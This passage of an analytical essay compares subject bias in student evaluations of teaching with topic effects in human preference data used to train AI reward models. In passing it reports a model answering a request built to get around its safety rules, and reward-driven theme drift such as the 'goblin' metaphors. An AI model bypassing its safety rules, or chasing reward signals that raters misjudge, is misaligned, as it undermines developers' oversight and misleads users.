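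The same adjustment also penalizes a good teacher who gets reluctant students to like statistics, because it counts their new enthusiasm as an advantage the teacher started with. Adjusting for motivation and workload narrowed the gap between programming and process courses in the Finnish degree by 0.20 points, but some of that reduction may have been an effect of teaching. Asking students about their interest before the first class, as Uttl and colleagues did, avoids the problem.

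### What happens when one teacher changes course?

Marsh's study of 1,364 classes compared students' prior interest and their reasons for taking the course. Benton and Cashin report that these answers correlated at 0.49 between classes of the same course taught by different teachers, and at 0.34 between different courses taught by the same teacher. Interest therefore seems to depend more on the course than on the teacher. The study found the opposite pattern in ratings of the teaching, which depended more on the teacher.

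This limits how much interest can explain. If interest had a very strong effect on ratings, two teachers of the same unpopular course should get more similar ratings than they do. The course does matter somewhat, though. Ratings of the same teacher correlated at 0.71 when the teacher repeated a course and at 0.52 when the courses were different.

In another study, Marsh and two colleagues asked teachers to rate their own teaching in two of their courses. Students tended to give higher ratings to the course the teacher thought had gone better, and the median correlation between teachers' and students' ratings was 0.49. This suggests that teaching quality causes some of the differences in ratings between one teacher's courses. However, a teacher may conclude that a course is going badly because the students are bored, so both ratings could reflect the students' lack of interest.

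Neither study compared the same teacher's ratings in quantitative and non-quantitative courses, nor did the study at Comillas. They show that a teacher's ratings can change with the course and the students, but not how much higher the same person would be rated for teaching law instead of statistics.

### Grades and workload

Students usually fill in the form before they get their final grade, so the grade they expect could affect their ratings. Benton and Cashin report correlations of 0.10 to 0.30 between expected grades and ratings. Lenient grading could produce such a correlation if students reward teachers for unearned marks, which would be a bias. But students who learn more should also expect higher grades and rate the teaching higher, and keen students may do the same.

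Benton and Cashin favour learning as the main reason for the correlation between grades and ratings, with some role for students' own characteristics. In two studies they cite, students' reports of how much they had learned and their desire to take the course accounted for most of the correlation. They also cite Centra's study of more than 50,000 classes, which found that expected grades generally had no effect on ratings after adjustment for students' reported progress and other factors. Both arguments rely on reported learning, which is itself an opinion about the course. A student who is pleased with an easy A may report having learned a lot, so adjusting for reported learning could hide the effect of lenient grading.

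Differences in grades could explain a substantial part of the gap in ratings, but well short of all of it. At Comillas, undergraduates averaged 6.49 out of 10 in quantitative courses and about 7.28 in other courses. At master's level the averages were 7.44 and about 7.65, so the gap in grades was smaller, as was the gap in ratings. Arroyo-Barrigüete and colleagues cite an estimate that raising a student's grade by one point raises the teacher's rating by 0.2 to 0.4 points. If that applied at Comillas, grades would explain between 0.16 and 0.32 points of the 0.99-point gap in undergraduate ratings.

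The evidence on workload is less consistent. Several studies based on RateMyProfessor.com, and the earlier study at Comillas, found that students prefer easy courses. Benton and Cashin report the opposite, a small positive correlation between ratings and difficulty. One study they discuss found higher ratings for lighter workloads, but when Marsh re-analysed its data, ratings rose with the time students found valuable and fell with the time they considered wasted. Centra found that ratings in a large set of classes were highest where students considered the difficulty "just right", though this relationship was weak.

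Benton and Ryalls (2016) cite data from nearly 500,000 classes at more than 300 institutions to show that demanding teachers get higher ratings. Students judged how demanding a teacher was by saying whether the teacher had challenged them and set high standards. Whether students describe heavy work as a challenge or a burden may depend on whether they like the teacher. Marsh's distinction between valuable and wasted time has the same problem.

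To explain the subject gap, it helps to separate the difficulty of the subject from the demands of the teacher. The IDEA Center tries to do this by removing the part of perceived difficulty that it can attribute to the teacher, such as the amount of reading. When students still found the subject hard after that adjustment, they usually gave somewhat lower ratings, although they also reported more progress in learning facts and principles. This suggests that hard subjects get slightly lower ratings even when students feel they are learning. Difficulty here means how hard something is to learn, whereas for someone rating an AI answer it often means how hard it is to tell whether the answer is right.

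Class size probably matters least. Benton and Cashin give an average correlation of −0.09 between class size and ratings, so size accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation in ratings. Compulsory courses generally get slightly lower ratings, but some compulsory courses in a student's main subject are very popular. Science and mathematics electives that students take only to meet a breadth requirement are less popular. Students' interest in the subject therefore seems to explain the pattern better than whether the course is compulsory.

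### Do ratings reflect learning at all?

Marsh's definition of bias requires an independent measure of good teaching, and the obvious candidate is how much students learn. Researchers compare ratings with learning in multi-section studies, in which a large course is split into sections that share a syllabus and final exam but have different teachers. If students can recognise good teaching, the sections with the highest-rated teachers should also have the best exam results.

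In 1981 Peter Cohen combined the results of many such studies and found an average correlation of 0.43, which is moderate at best. *Do the Best Teachers Get the Best Ratings?* points out that, at this correlation, ratings account for about 18 per cent of the variation in learning. Supporters of student ratings used Cohen's figure as their main evidence for decades.

Uttl, White and Wong Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, argued that the figure was largely a product of small studies. Many of the studies had ten sections or fewer, and some had only five. With five sections, a correlation has to be about 0.88 to be statistically significant, compared with 0.36 for thirty sections. If journals prefer significant results, published small studies will tend to show very high correlations. Uttl and colleagues found this pattern, with correlations around 0.9 in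 some tiny studies and much lower ones in large studies.

They collected 97 studies and estimated what a very large study would find, based on how the results changed with the number of sections. They also looked separately at the 34 studies that adjusted for students' earlier knowledge or ability. This adjustment matters because students rarely join sections at random, and able students might choose popular teachers.

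| Analysis | Correlation between ratings and learning |
|---|---|
| Cohen's 1981 average | 0.43 |
| Cohen's data, corrected for small studies | 0.27 |
| All 97 studies | 0.23 |
| All 97 studies, corrected for small studies | 0.12 |
| 34 studies with controls for ability | 0.16 |
| 34 studies with controls for ability, corrected for small studies | −0.06 |

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the last figure runs from −0.17 to 0.07. Uttl and colleagues conclude that students do not learn more from highly rated teachers. The correction involves some judgement, but other methods gave estimates between −0.03 and 0.08 for the same 34 studies, all far below Cohen's 0.43.

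Uttl, Cnudde and White (2019), in *Conflict of interest explains the size of student evaluation of teaching*, found that authors with ties to companies that sell rating forms reported the highest correlations between ratings and learning, while those with no identifiable conflict of interest found almost no correlation. Studies from before 1981 had an average correlation of 0.31, and later ones 0.06. The earlier studies were also smaller and more often had authors with conflicts of interest, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered most.

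Most of the replies come from the IDEA Center, which has an interest in the outcome. The sceptics' case depends heavily on one researcher, Bob Uttl, who led both meta-analyses as well as the interest study and the New York study of mathematics and English.

Before the 97-study analysis came out, Benton and Ryalls noted that student ratings agree with other judgements of teaching, including those of colleagues, administrators and trained observers. Benton and Cashin put the average correlation with trained observers' judgements at 0.50, based on five studies. This is good evidence that students notice something about teaching that other people notice too. But a clear and lively lecture can impress an observer who doesn't know how much anyone learned from it.

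Benton and Cashin also argue that exam results are an imperfect measure of teaching, because they depend on students' ability and motivation and contain errors. These errors would make the correlation look smaller than it is. They could hide a weak relationship, but are unlikely to explain why a strong one disappears in the larger studies.

Benton and Li (2019), in *Judging the Credibility of Quantitative Student Ratings of Instruction Research*, criticise several studies that are sceptical of student ratings. One is Carrell and West's 2010 study of the US Air Force Academy, where students were assigned to teachers at random. It found that students with highly rated teachers did worse in later courses. Benton and Li object that Carrell and West began with unsupported claims about teachers who lower standards to please students. This objection concerns how the study justified its question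 and doesn't offer another explanation for the result. Benton and Li do not discuss the 97-study analysis.

Some individual studies find a stronger relationship between ratings and learning. The largest recent study that Benton and Ryalls cite covered 82 sections and found a correlation of 0.21. *Validation of a Short Scale for Student Evaluation of Teaching Ratings* reports a statistically significant correlation of 0.26 at a polytechnic in Ecuador. It is therefore plausible that the relationship is small but positive in some settings, but ratings would still be a poor guide to which of two teachers' students had learned more.

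Marsh argues that interest is not a bias because keen students learn more and therefore give higher ratings. This argument is much weaker if classes that learn more don't generally give higher ratings, since interest must then affect ratings in some other way. Cashin's explanation is weaker too, because a low rating for a statistics course would then be little evidence of poor teaching.

Multi-section studies compare teachers of the same course, whose students all take the same exam. Statistics and English students have no exam in common, so even a perfect correlation between ratings and exam scores within each course couldn't show whether the difference between the two subjects' ratings matched a difference in teaching.

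## Which topic effects survive when raters compare two answers to one prompt?

Unlike students who rate different courses, a rater who compares two chatbot answers sees two responses to the same prompt. If the topic raises or lowers the ratings of both answers equally, the effect cancels out, so topic can change which answer wins only by affecting the two answers differently.

### Why a constant offset cancels

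Suppose a rater's feelings about a prompt *x* raise or lower the score of every answer to it by the same amount, *c(x)*. The score *r(x, y)* becomes *r(x, y) + c(x)*, and the difference between two answers is:

[r(x, y1) + c(x)] − [r(x, y2) + c(x)] = r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)

The Bradley–Terry probability and the training loss depend only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so a topic effect that adds the same amount to both scores changes neither. This holds even if the amount is large or varies between prompts and raters, as long as each rater adds it equally to both answers.

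A rater who dislikes mathematics will therefore choose between two mathematics answers the same way as an otherwise identical rater who loves it. But same-prompt comparisons can't correct an offset that a reward model picks up in some other way. If a reward model scores every mathematics answer 5 points too low, its loss on these comparisons is the same as if it scored those answers correctly.

Rankings of whole models have a milder version of this problem. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) fits a Bradley–Terry model to about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. The votes determine the differences between the chatbots' scores but not their average, which the researchers set to 1,000. One constant is enough because the votes link all the chatbots to each other. A reward model has a separate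 free constant for every prompt, because raters never compare answers to different prompts.

The following example has two answers in each subject and an offset of −0.7 for mathematics:

| Answer | True quality | Offset | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better essay | 4.2 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Worse essay | 3.6 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Better mathematics answer | 4.2 | −0.7 | 3.5 |
| Worse mathematics answer | 3.6 | −0.7 | 2.9 |

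Within each subject, the better answer scores 0.6 higher regardless of the offset, so a rater prefers it with probability sigmoid(0.6), or about 0.65.

Suppose a developer pools all four answers and keeps the two with the highest ratings for further training. Both are essays, and an essay of quality 3.6 is kept over a mathematics answer of quality 4.2. This happens only if the offset lowers the mathematics rating by more than the 0.6-point difference in quality. With an offset of −0.5, the better mathematics answer would have scored 3.7 and been kept. If the developer had instead chosen the best answer to each prompt, both answers of quality 4.2 would have been kept.

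An offset can also show up if raters are allowed to reject both answers. On Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena, users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for one, call a tie or say that both are bad. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, studied 128,317 of these votes, of which 15 per cent were "both bad". Their model treats rejection as a third option with its own score, which can vary with the prompt:

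P(both bad) = e^(v0) / (e^(v0) + e^(v1) + e^(v2))

Here *v1* and *v2* are the scores of the two answers and *v0* is the score of rejecting both. If the answers score 0.6 and 0 and rejecting both scores −1, about 12 per cent of users reject both. Lowering both answers' scores by 0.7 raises that to about 21 per cent, while the users who pick an answer still split 65 to 35. A dislike of mathematics could therefore produce more "both bad" votes without changing this split. But worse answers or higher standards would have the same effect, so we can't identify a dislike from these votes alone.

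Some developers discard comparisons in which a rater rejects both answers. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, NVIDIA's public dataset of about 40,000 comparisons, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) removed every comparison that at least one annotator had marked as having no valid answer. If raters mark both answers down equally on an unpopular topic, a rule like this could leave a reward model with fewer examples on that topic, even though the offset doesn't change which answers win.

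### Topics on which raters disagree more

A topic can change the difference between two scores if it makes good and bad answers harder to tell apart. Suppose 65 per cent of raters prefer the better answer on an easy topic, but only 55 per cent do on a hard one. The Bradley–Terry formula can be turned round to give the difference in scores that fits a share *p* of the votes:

score difference = ln(p / (1 − p))

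This gives about 0.6 for the easy topic and 0.2 for the hard one. Even if the answers differ equally in quality, the reward model learns a reward difference only a third as large on the hard topic. The policy then gains less reward for writing the better answer on that topic.

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that raters disagreed less about mathematics than about other subjects, the opposite of what we would expect if mathematics were such a topic. The study used 5,651 pairs of long research reports written by AI systems. Three experts, from a pool of 16 people with at least a master's degree, compared each pair. Lv and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree.

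Kappa can be converted into a score difference if every pair on a topic splits the experts in the same proportion and neither report has a built-in advantage. The share of experts who prefer the more popular report is then (1 + √kappa) / 2.

| Topic | Kappa | Share preferring the more popular report | Fitted score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law and regulation | 0.503 | 85% | 1.77 |
| Science and technology | 0.476 | 84% | 1.70 |
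| Daily life | 0.371 | 80% | 1.41 |
| Arts | 0.348 | 79% | 1.36 |

By this rough calculation, a reward model would learn a score difference about a quarter smaller for arts than for law. That is far less than the threefold reduction in the example, and it affects arts more than science. Raters may also agree less on arts because their tastes differ, in which case the smaller score difference accurately summarizes what people prefer.

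However, Lv and colleagues removed reports with obvious factual errors before the experts saw them, so the experts had less need to catch mistakes, which may be the hardest part of judging a technical answer.

*DualEval* (2026) provides indirect evidence about mathematics. It tested how often two reward models predicted which answer a person had preferred, leaving out ties. The more accurate model was right on 87.5 per cent of 120 mathematics comparisons, 73.9 per cent of 195 coding comparisons and 74.2 per cent of 376 general ones. The other was less accurate overall but also did best on mathematics, at 70.8 per cent.

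The mathematics votes must have been fairly consistent, because hardly any predictor could have reached 87.5 per cent if people had preferred the better answer only 55 per cent of the time. This may be partly because many pairs contained one right and one wrong answer, which would make the choice easy. Excluding ties also removes pairs that users couldn't separate.

In NVIDIA's dataset, agreement was almost identical across general prompts (0.896), science and mathematics (0.894) and code (0.897), measured by a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. We can infer little from these figures about how hard each subject was to judge, because Wang and colleagues kept only the three most similar judgements of each pair and dropped the pair if even those three differed widely. A subject that was hard to judge would therefore have lost more pairs instead of showing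 lower agreement. They also required science and mathematics annotators to have a relevant degree and code annotators to have software engineering experience, so less qualified raters might agree less.

Raters can also agree and be wrong. If most of them believe the same confidently stated mistake, their labels will be consistent, and the reward model will learn to score the mistaken answer higher.

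### Topics on which raters reward different things

Raters may also weigh features differently in different subjects. Suppose one answer is more accurate by 1 unit and the other is longer by 1 unit. If accuracy has a weight of 0.8 and length a weight of 0.2, the more accurate answer leads by 0.6 and wins 65 per cent of comparisons. If the weights on another topic are 0.3 and 0.5, the more accurate answer trails by 0.2 and wins only 45 per cent.

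Votes on Chatbot Arena show that a prompt's topic affects which model wins. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) sorts prompts into 20 topics and adjusts each model's score separately for each topic. Raising every model's score on a topic by the same amount would leave the differences between models unchanged, so the adjustments can only capture how a topic helps some models more than others.

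In a release of 135,634 votes from 2025, related models tended to do better or worse than expected on the same topics. The correlation was 0.34 higher for two versions of one model than for unrelated models, and 0.15 higher for models of different generations from one company. Random noise in the votes would not produce this pattern. But it isn't necessarily bias, since a family of models may really be better at programming than at poetry, and a reward model should learn that.

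Fradkin and colleagues come closer to measuring what users value. Their model lets the weight on accuracy, length and formatting vary with three numbers that summarise the text of the prompt. They found that users valued accuracy most, but how much it mattered depended on the prompt. The three numbers don't correspond to school subjects, so the result doesn't show whether users care more about accuracy in mathematics than in history.

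In a simulation based on these estimates, Fradkin and colleagues picked among answers from ten models. Choosing by prompt alone beat the single best model 54 per cent of the time, and taking the user's tastes into account as well raised that to 65 per cent. Differences between users therefore seem to matter more than differences between prompts.

Stronger evidence that the effect of style depends on the subject comes from AI graders. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote good answers to 60 questions, with 20 each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They then rewrote each answer in three ways, adding grammar errors, slang or non-native phrasing while trying to keep the content the same. Two AI models graded every version from 1 to 10, with instructions to ignore style. These were the average penalties for essays:

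| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Slang and informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

In mathematics and programming, Jadhav and colleagues found only one statistically significant penalty. Qwen took 0.40 points off mathematics answers with non-native phrasing. The models graded one answer at a time, but because the penalty applies to only one version of each answer, it would also appear if Qwen compared the two versions.

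Part of the contrast may come from the scale, because both models gave most mathematics answers nearly full marks whatever their style. Slang may also weaken an essay's argument but not the solution of an equation. The graders were language models, so the results apply most directly to developers who use AI judgements as preference labels.

Tone also influences human raters. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides in a confident or hesitant tone. Paid annotators found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and they missed more errors in confident answers. Ratings of an answer's assertiveness correlated at 0.68 with ratings of its quality, though good answers may also sound more assertive.

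Hosking and colleagues suggest that annotators rely on superficial features when the alternative, such as checking facts, takes more effort, though they did not compare topics. If so, a confident tone should help an answer most on technical topics, where facts are hardest to check. This topic-dependent effect would make labels less accurate but might not reduce agreement between annotators.

### The gender gap in mathematical courses

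A subject can also change how students compare two teachers. *Gender Bias in Teaching Evaluations* (Mengel, Sauermann and Zölitz, 2018) analysed 19,952 evaluations from the business and economics school of Maastricht University in the Netherlands. The school randomly assigns the students in each course to groups of up to 15, each with its own instructor. Mengel and colleagues compared instructors within the same course, so any dislike of the subject lowered all their ratings equally and cancelled out.

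Students rated women lower than men, and the gap was larger in courses that required mathematical or statistical skills. The table gives the gap as a percentage of the standard deviation of ratings.

| Type of course | Gap among male students | Gap among female students |
|---|---|---|
| Without mathematical content | 17% | 4% |
| With mathematical content | 32% | 28% |

The 4 per cent gap could easily be due to chance. Male students rated women about 0.2 points lower on the five-point scale across all courses, so 32 per cent corresponds to roughly 0.3 points.

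Weaker teaching does not seem to explain the gap. Students with a female instructor did not get significantly lower grades overall or study longer, and in most courses they took a central exam that their own instructor did not mark. Students did not know their grades when they filled in the form. Male students also gave lower ratings to the textbooks and other materials when their instructor was a woman, although every group in a course used the same ones.

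Mengel and colleagues suspect that the stereotype of women being worse at mathematics contributes, but they can't identify the mechanism. Women may also teach in a style that students like less but learn from equally well. They therefore use "gender bias" for any gap that grades and effort don't explain, without assuming discrimination.

Whatever the cause, mathematical content was associated with a larger difference in ratings between two instructors of the same course. Comparing AI answers to the same prompt would not remove this kind of effect. Chatbots have no obvious gender, but raters might, for example, penalize a hesitant tone more in a mathematics answer than in an essay.

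### A hypothesis about distressed raters

Raters' preferences might also depend on the state they are in. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesize that annotators under prolonged strain, such as from reading about abuse or suicide, come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. They give a plan for testing this but present no data.

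Their version of the Bradley–Terry model lets a rater's scores depend on a state *s*:

P(y1 preferred to y2 in state s) = sigmoid(r(x, y1, s) − r(x, y2, s))

Like a topic offset, a rater's bad mood cancels out if it lowers both scores equally. The mood matters only if it makes one kind of answer more attractive than the other.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate the possible size of the shift with invented numbers. Suppose strain affects 20 per cent of labels and, in those, raises the probability of choosing the comforting answer by 15 percentage points. Across all labels, the probability rises by 3 points, say from 0.50 to 0.53, and the fitted score difference rises by about 0.12. Collecting more labels under the same conditions doesn't remove the shift, because the shift always favours the comforting answer.

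The effect on the policy depends on how strongly the developer penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point. In an idealised calculation, the odds of the comforting answer rise by a factor of e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1 the odds rise by 13 per cent, and with λ = 0.1 they more than triple.

The hypothesis predicts a topic effect because distressing prompts are more common on some topics than others. Raters' preference for comforting answers should be strongest on prompts about trauma or loneliness and close to normal on neutral questions. The hypothesis gives no particular reason to expect a shift on mathematics.

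The evidence for strain comes mostly from content moderators, who do related work but don't usually compare chatbot answers. To test whether annotators' preferences change as they see more distressing material, researchers would need records that only developers and their contractors have. The hypothesis would be weaker if labels stayed stable over time after adjusting for topic, model version and changes in the instructions.

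### Ties and the top of the scale

When a rating scale has a maximum, a constant topic offset can change the gap between two answers to the same prompt. Suppose raters add 1.4 points to every essay and subtract 0.7 from every mathematics answer, on a scale that stops at 5. Two essays of quality 4.2 and 3.6 would get 5.6 and 5.0 without the limit, but both get 5. Two mathematics answers of the same quality get 3.5 and 2.9. If a developer turns these ratings into comparisons, the better mathematics answer wins but the two essays tie.

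When raters compare two answers, no top mark can hide the difference between them, but raters may still call a tie if both answers seem good enough. The effect on the reward model depends on how the developer handles ties. Suppose 40 per cent of comparisons on a topic are ties, and the better answer wins 65 per cent of the rest. If the developer drops the ties, the fitted score difference stays at about 0.6 but is estimated from fewer comparisons. If each tie counts as half a win for both answers, the better answer's share falls to 59 per cent and the fitted difference to below 0.4.

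Wang and colleagues left ties out when they trained their reward models, while Fradkin and colleagues counted them as half wins. Bakshi and colleagues show that this choice matters in a set of 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes. When they dropped ties, votes between two versions of the same model were 1.37 times as one-sided as the models' scores implied, relative to votes between unrelated models. When they counted ties as half wins, the figure was 1.19. Ties were more common between versions of the same model (44 per cent) than between unrelated models (35 per cent). The choice could affect results for a topic with many ties in the same way.

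The companies that supply annotators can create a similar effect. In NVIDIA's dataset, one company handled general, science and code prompts, and its annotators mostly judged one answer "better". Another handled non-English prompts, and its annotators more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained their annotators differently, or that the non-English prompts were easier. If a developer sent all its mathematics prompts to one company, the rating habits of that company's annotators would look like an effect of mathematics.

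The rating scale can also change a gender gap in teaching evaluations. According to The Society Pages, a sociology website, Lauren Rivera and András Tilcsik studied a North American university that switched from a 10-point to a 6-point scale. On the 10-point scale, in the most male-dominated fields, 31.4 per cent of male professors received the highest score, compared with 19.5 per cent of female professors. The researchers compared the same professors teaching the same courses and found that the switch significantly changed the gender gap in those fields.

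### Prompts that leave the subject open

The cancellation also fails when the prompt doesn't fix the subject. If a user asks for an interesting fact, one answer might be about prime numbers and the other about Jane Austen. The offset then belongs to the answer instead of the prompt. If *q* is the quality of an answer and *c(topic of y)* is the offset for the topic it chose, the difference between the two scores is:

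q(y1) − q(y2) + c(topic of y1) − c(topic of y2)

If mathematics had an offset of −0.7 and two answers were equally good, raters would choose the one about prime numbers 33 per cent of the time. Even if that answer were better by 0.6, it would win slightly less than half of the comparisons. The reward model would learn to score answers on other subjects higher, and the policy would learn to avoid mathematics when the prompt allowed another subject.

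OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models started mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The company had trained the models to adopt a "Nerdy" personality when users selected it, and the reward for that personality tended to favour answers with creature words. When OpenAI compared answers to the same problem, those with "goblin" or "gremlin" scored higher on average in 76.2 per cent of the datasets it checked.

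The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of those that mentioned goblins. During training, the reward applied only to answers given with the Nerdy instructions, but creature words became more common by nearly the same proportion in answers given without them.

The case shows that a reward can favour a theme among answers to the same prompt, and that a policy can carry the theme into other conversations. OpenAI does not say whether the reward came from human labels, so the case is not evidence that raters prefer answers that mention goblins. The case also involves metaphors, which are a smaller choice than the subject of a whole answer.

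Two answers to the same prompt share a subject but can differ in how much mathematics they use. For example, a model can explain compound interest with a formula or with a story about a savings account. Raters who dislike mathematics might prefer the story, even if the formula would be more useful to the person who asked. The students' bias could most easily enter pairwise comparisons this way, because it would affect the answer with more mathematics. Researchers could test this by asking people to compare answers that differ only in how much mathematical notation they use.

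## Do people score AI answers on some topics higher than on others?

Chatbot users tend to rate help with writing, research and personal matters higher than help with data analysis, technical problems or images. Like student evaluations, these are single ratings averaged by topic, and different people usually rate different topics.

### Ratings of different kinds of work

*Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) studied Bing Copilot, a free chatbot from Microsoft. The researchers sampled about 100,000 American conversations from January to September 2024 in which the user had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. A language model matched each conversation to work activities, such as editing documents or calculating financial data, from a list of 332 in the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. For each activity, the researchers calculated the share of conversations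 that got a thumbs up. If a thumbs up counts as 1 and a thumbs down as 0, this share is an average rating, much like a class average.

The share was at least 50 per cent for every common activity (one that appeared in at least 1 per cent of the conversations), so the best-rated and worst-rated common activities were at most 50 percentage points apart. Of the 15 common activities with the highest shares, six involved researching subjects such as health, law and culture, four involved evaluating or buying goods and services, and two involved writing or editing. Of the 15 with the lowest shares, five involved data analysis and five involved visual design.

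The low ratings for data analysis fit the pattern in student ratings, but the low ratings for visual design do not, because Benton and Cashin report that arts courses are among the highest rated. However, work activities are tasks rather than subjects, and the rating can depend on what the user wants done. For example, users were happier when Copilot helped them support or encourage someone else than when it tried to give that support itself.

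Tomlinson and colleagues also used a second language model to judge whether Copilot had completed each user's task. Activities with higher completion rates got more positive feedback. The correlation was 0.83 for activities defined by the user's goal and 0.76 for activities defined by what Copilot did. Judged completion therefore accounts for roughly 60 to 70 per cent of the variation in feedback between activities.

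Across individual conversations, the correlation was only 0.28, so completion accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation in whether a user clicked thumbs up. As with class averages, averaging over many conversations removes most of the differences between individuals. The two measures may also overlap, because the model that rates completion is given the whole conversation, including any complaints from the user. Even so, users seem to give lower ratings to the kinds of work that Copilot did less well.

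Completion rates by occupation allow a rough comparison with school subjects. The researchers averaged the rates for the activities that each occupation involves, whatever the actual jobs of the people who asked. These are some of the 40 occupations for which they considered Copilot most useful:

| Occupation | Tasks judged complete |
|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | 90% |
| Data scientists | 86% |
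| Historians | 85% |
| Statistical assistants | 84% |
| Writers and authors | 84% |
| Mathematicians | 74% |

Mathematicians had the lowest rate of the 40 occupations, but data scientists and statistical assistants were level with historians and writers. Copilot therefore doesn't seem to have been consistently worse at quantitative work, at least as judged by another language model.

*How People Use ChatGPT*, a working paper by economists at OpenAI and Harvard (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), sorted users' messages by topic. The sample was one message from each of 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and July 2025, according to Solveo's summary of the paper, *How People Actually Use ChatGPT?*. The researchers then inferred from what the user wrote next whether each interaction was good, bad or unknown.

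The paper gives its results as ratios of good interactions to bad ones. A ratio of *R* means that *R* / (*R* + 1) of the interactions with a clear label were good, and this share is easier to compare with thumbs-up shares.

| Interactions | Good-to-bad ratio | Share good, leaving out "unknown" |
|---|---|---|
| Self-expression | over 7 | over 87% |
| All topics, July 2025 | over 4 | over 80% |
| All topics, late 2024 | about 3 | about 75% |
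| Technical help | 2.7 | 73% |
| Multimedia | 1.7 | 63% |

Self-expression was at least 14 percentage points ahead of technical help and at least 24 ahead of multimedia. Both gaps are much larger than the roughly 5-point improvement across all topics between late 2024 and July 2025. But self-expression is a small part of ChatGPT's use, so its high ratio has little effect on the overall average.

Solveo reports that interactions went well more often when users asked for information or advice than when they asked ChatGPT to produce something. Direct user feedback showed the same advantage, according to a passage from the paper quoted in National Review. This agreement supports the classifier's results for kinds of request, but it doesn't confirm the ranking of topics.

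In both studies, the ratings for different topics came from different users, so differences between the topic averages could be due to the topics themselves or to how harshly those users rate.

The figures are also old for this field. Chatbots have become much better at data analysis since 2024, so a gap that came from poor answers may have shrunk. Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI in the Enterprise*, sorted 105,000 conversations with Microsoft's workplace chatbot from February 2026 into the same list of activities. But they measured success with a task-completion classifier and relied on the earlier study to validate it. The thumbs ratings in that study came from people using a free consumer product, and office workers may want different things from a chatbot.

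### Who gives feedback, and what a reply reveals

Tomlinson and colleagues warn that their thumbs data may not represent all conversations, because some users are more likely to give feedback and some tasks may be more likely to prompt it. The second problem could create a topic gap out of nothing. Suppose 80 per cent of users are satisfied with Copilot's writing and 80 per cent are satisfied with its data analysis, but they click at different rates:

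| | Writing | Data analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users who click | 4% | 2% |
| Dissatisfied users who click | 4% | 8% |
| Thumbs up per 1,000 conversations | 32 | 16 |
| Thumbs down per 1,000 conversations | 8 | 16 |
| Share of feedback that is positive | 80% | 50% |

The recorded gap is 30 percentage points, although users are equally satisfied with both activities. Such a gap might arise if a wrong number annoys people more than a clumsy sentence does, or if they take a correct number for granted.

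The researchers have some evidence against strong selection. They also sampled about 100,000 conversations regardless of feedback, and each activity's completion rate in that sample closely matched its rate in the thumbs sample, with a correlation above 0.9. In the example above, the thumbs sample would contain unusually many failed attempts at data analysis, so the completion rate for data analysis should be lower there. But thumbs and judged completion are only weakly related within a conversation, so even strong selection might change the completion rates very little.

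OpenAI's method avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on anyone clicking a button. But it uses a classifier to infer what users thought of an answer from their follow-up messages, which is not the same as a human label. Someone who has been writing about a break-up may thank the chatbot out of politeness, while someone fixing a program pastes in the next error message, even if the last answer solved half the problem. The method also misses users who got what they wanted and left without replying.

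A user's follow-up message helps predict whether they were satisfied with a chatbot's reply. *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (2022) describes a classifier that predicted satisfaction from the conversation and the reply alone with about 75 per cent accuracy, averaged over satisfied and dissatisfied users. Adding the user's next message raised this to about 95 per cent.

The next message helped the classifier less with ordinary users of a public chatbot, who did not have to explain what was wrong with a bad reply. It raised the classifier's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, from 65 to 71 out of 100. The classifier had not been trained on this data, which may explain part of the drop in performance. ChatGPT's users don't have to explain their dissatisfaction either.

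Positive replies can also reflect what the user asked for more than how good the answer was. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that prompts followed by positive feedback were slightly lower in quality and more toxic than randomly chosen prompts. In one example, a user was pleased that the model answered a request designed to get around its safety rules. A topic that attracts many such requests could get high ratings for answers that a developer wouldn't want to encourage.

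### Small talk with a voice assistant

Researchers related ratings to topics before the current generation of chatbots. *Audrey* (Hong, Liang and colleagues, 2020) describes a chatbot that the University of Michigan entered in the Alexa Prize, Amazon's competition for conversational programs. Owners of Alexa devices who said "let's chat" got one of ten competing programs at random and could rate the conversation from 1 to 5 afterwards. Audrey averaged 3.25 in the semi-finals.

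Hong and colleagues used 16,404 rated conversations to estimate how the rating changed with each turn that the chatbot Audrey spent on a topic. Their regression adjusted for factors such as conversation length and the opening question.

| Topic | Change in rating per turn | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Pets | +0.055 | 0.016 |
| Games | +0.043 | 0.014 |
| Fitness | +0.039 | 0.007 |
| Food | +0.034 | 0.009 |
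| Art | +0.031 | 0.013 |
| Science | +0.027 | 0.014 |
| Sports | +0.016 | 0.015 |

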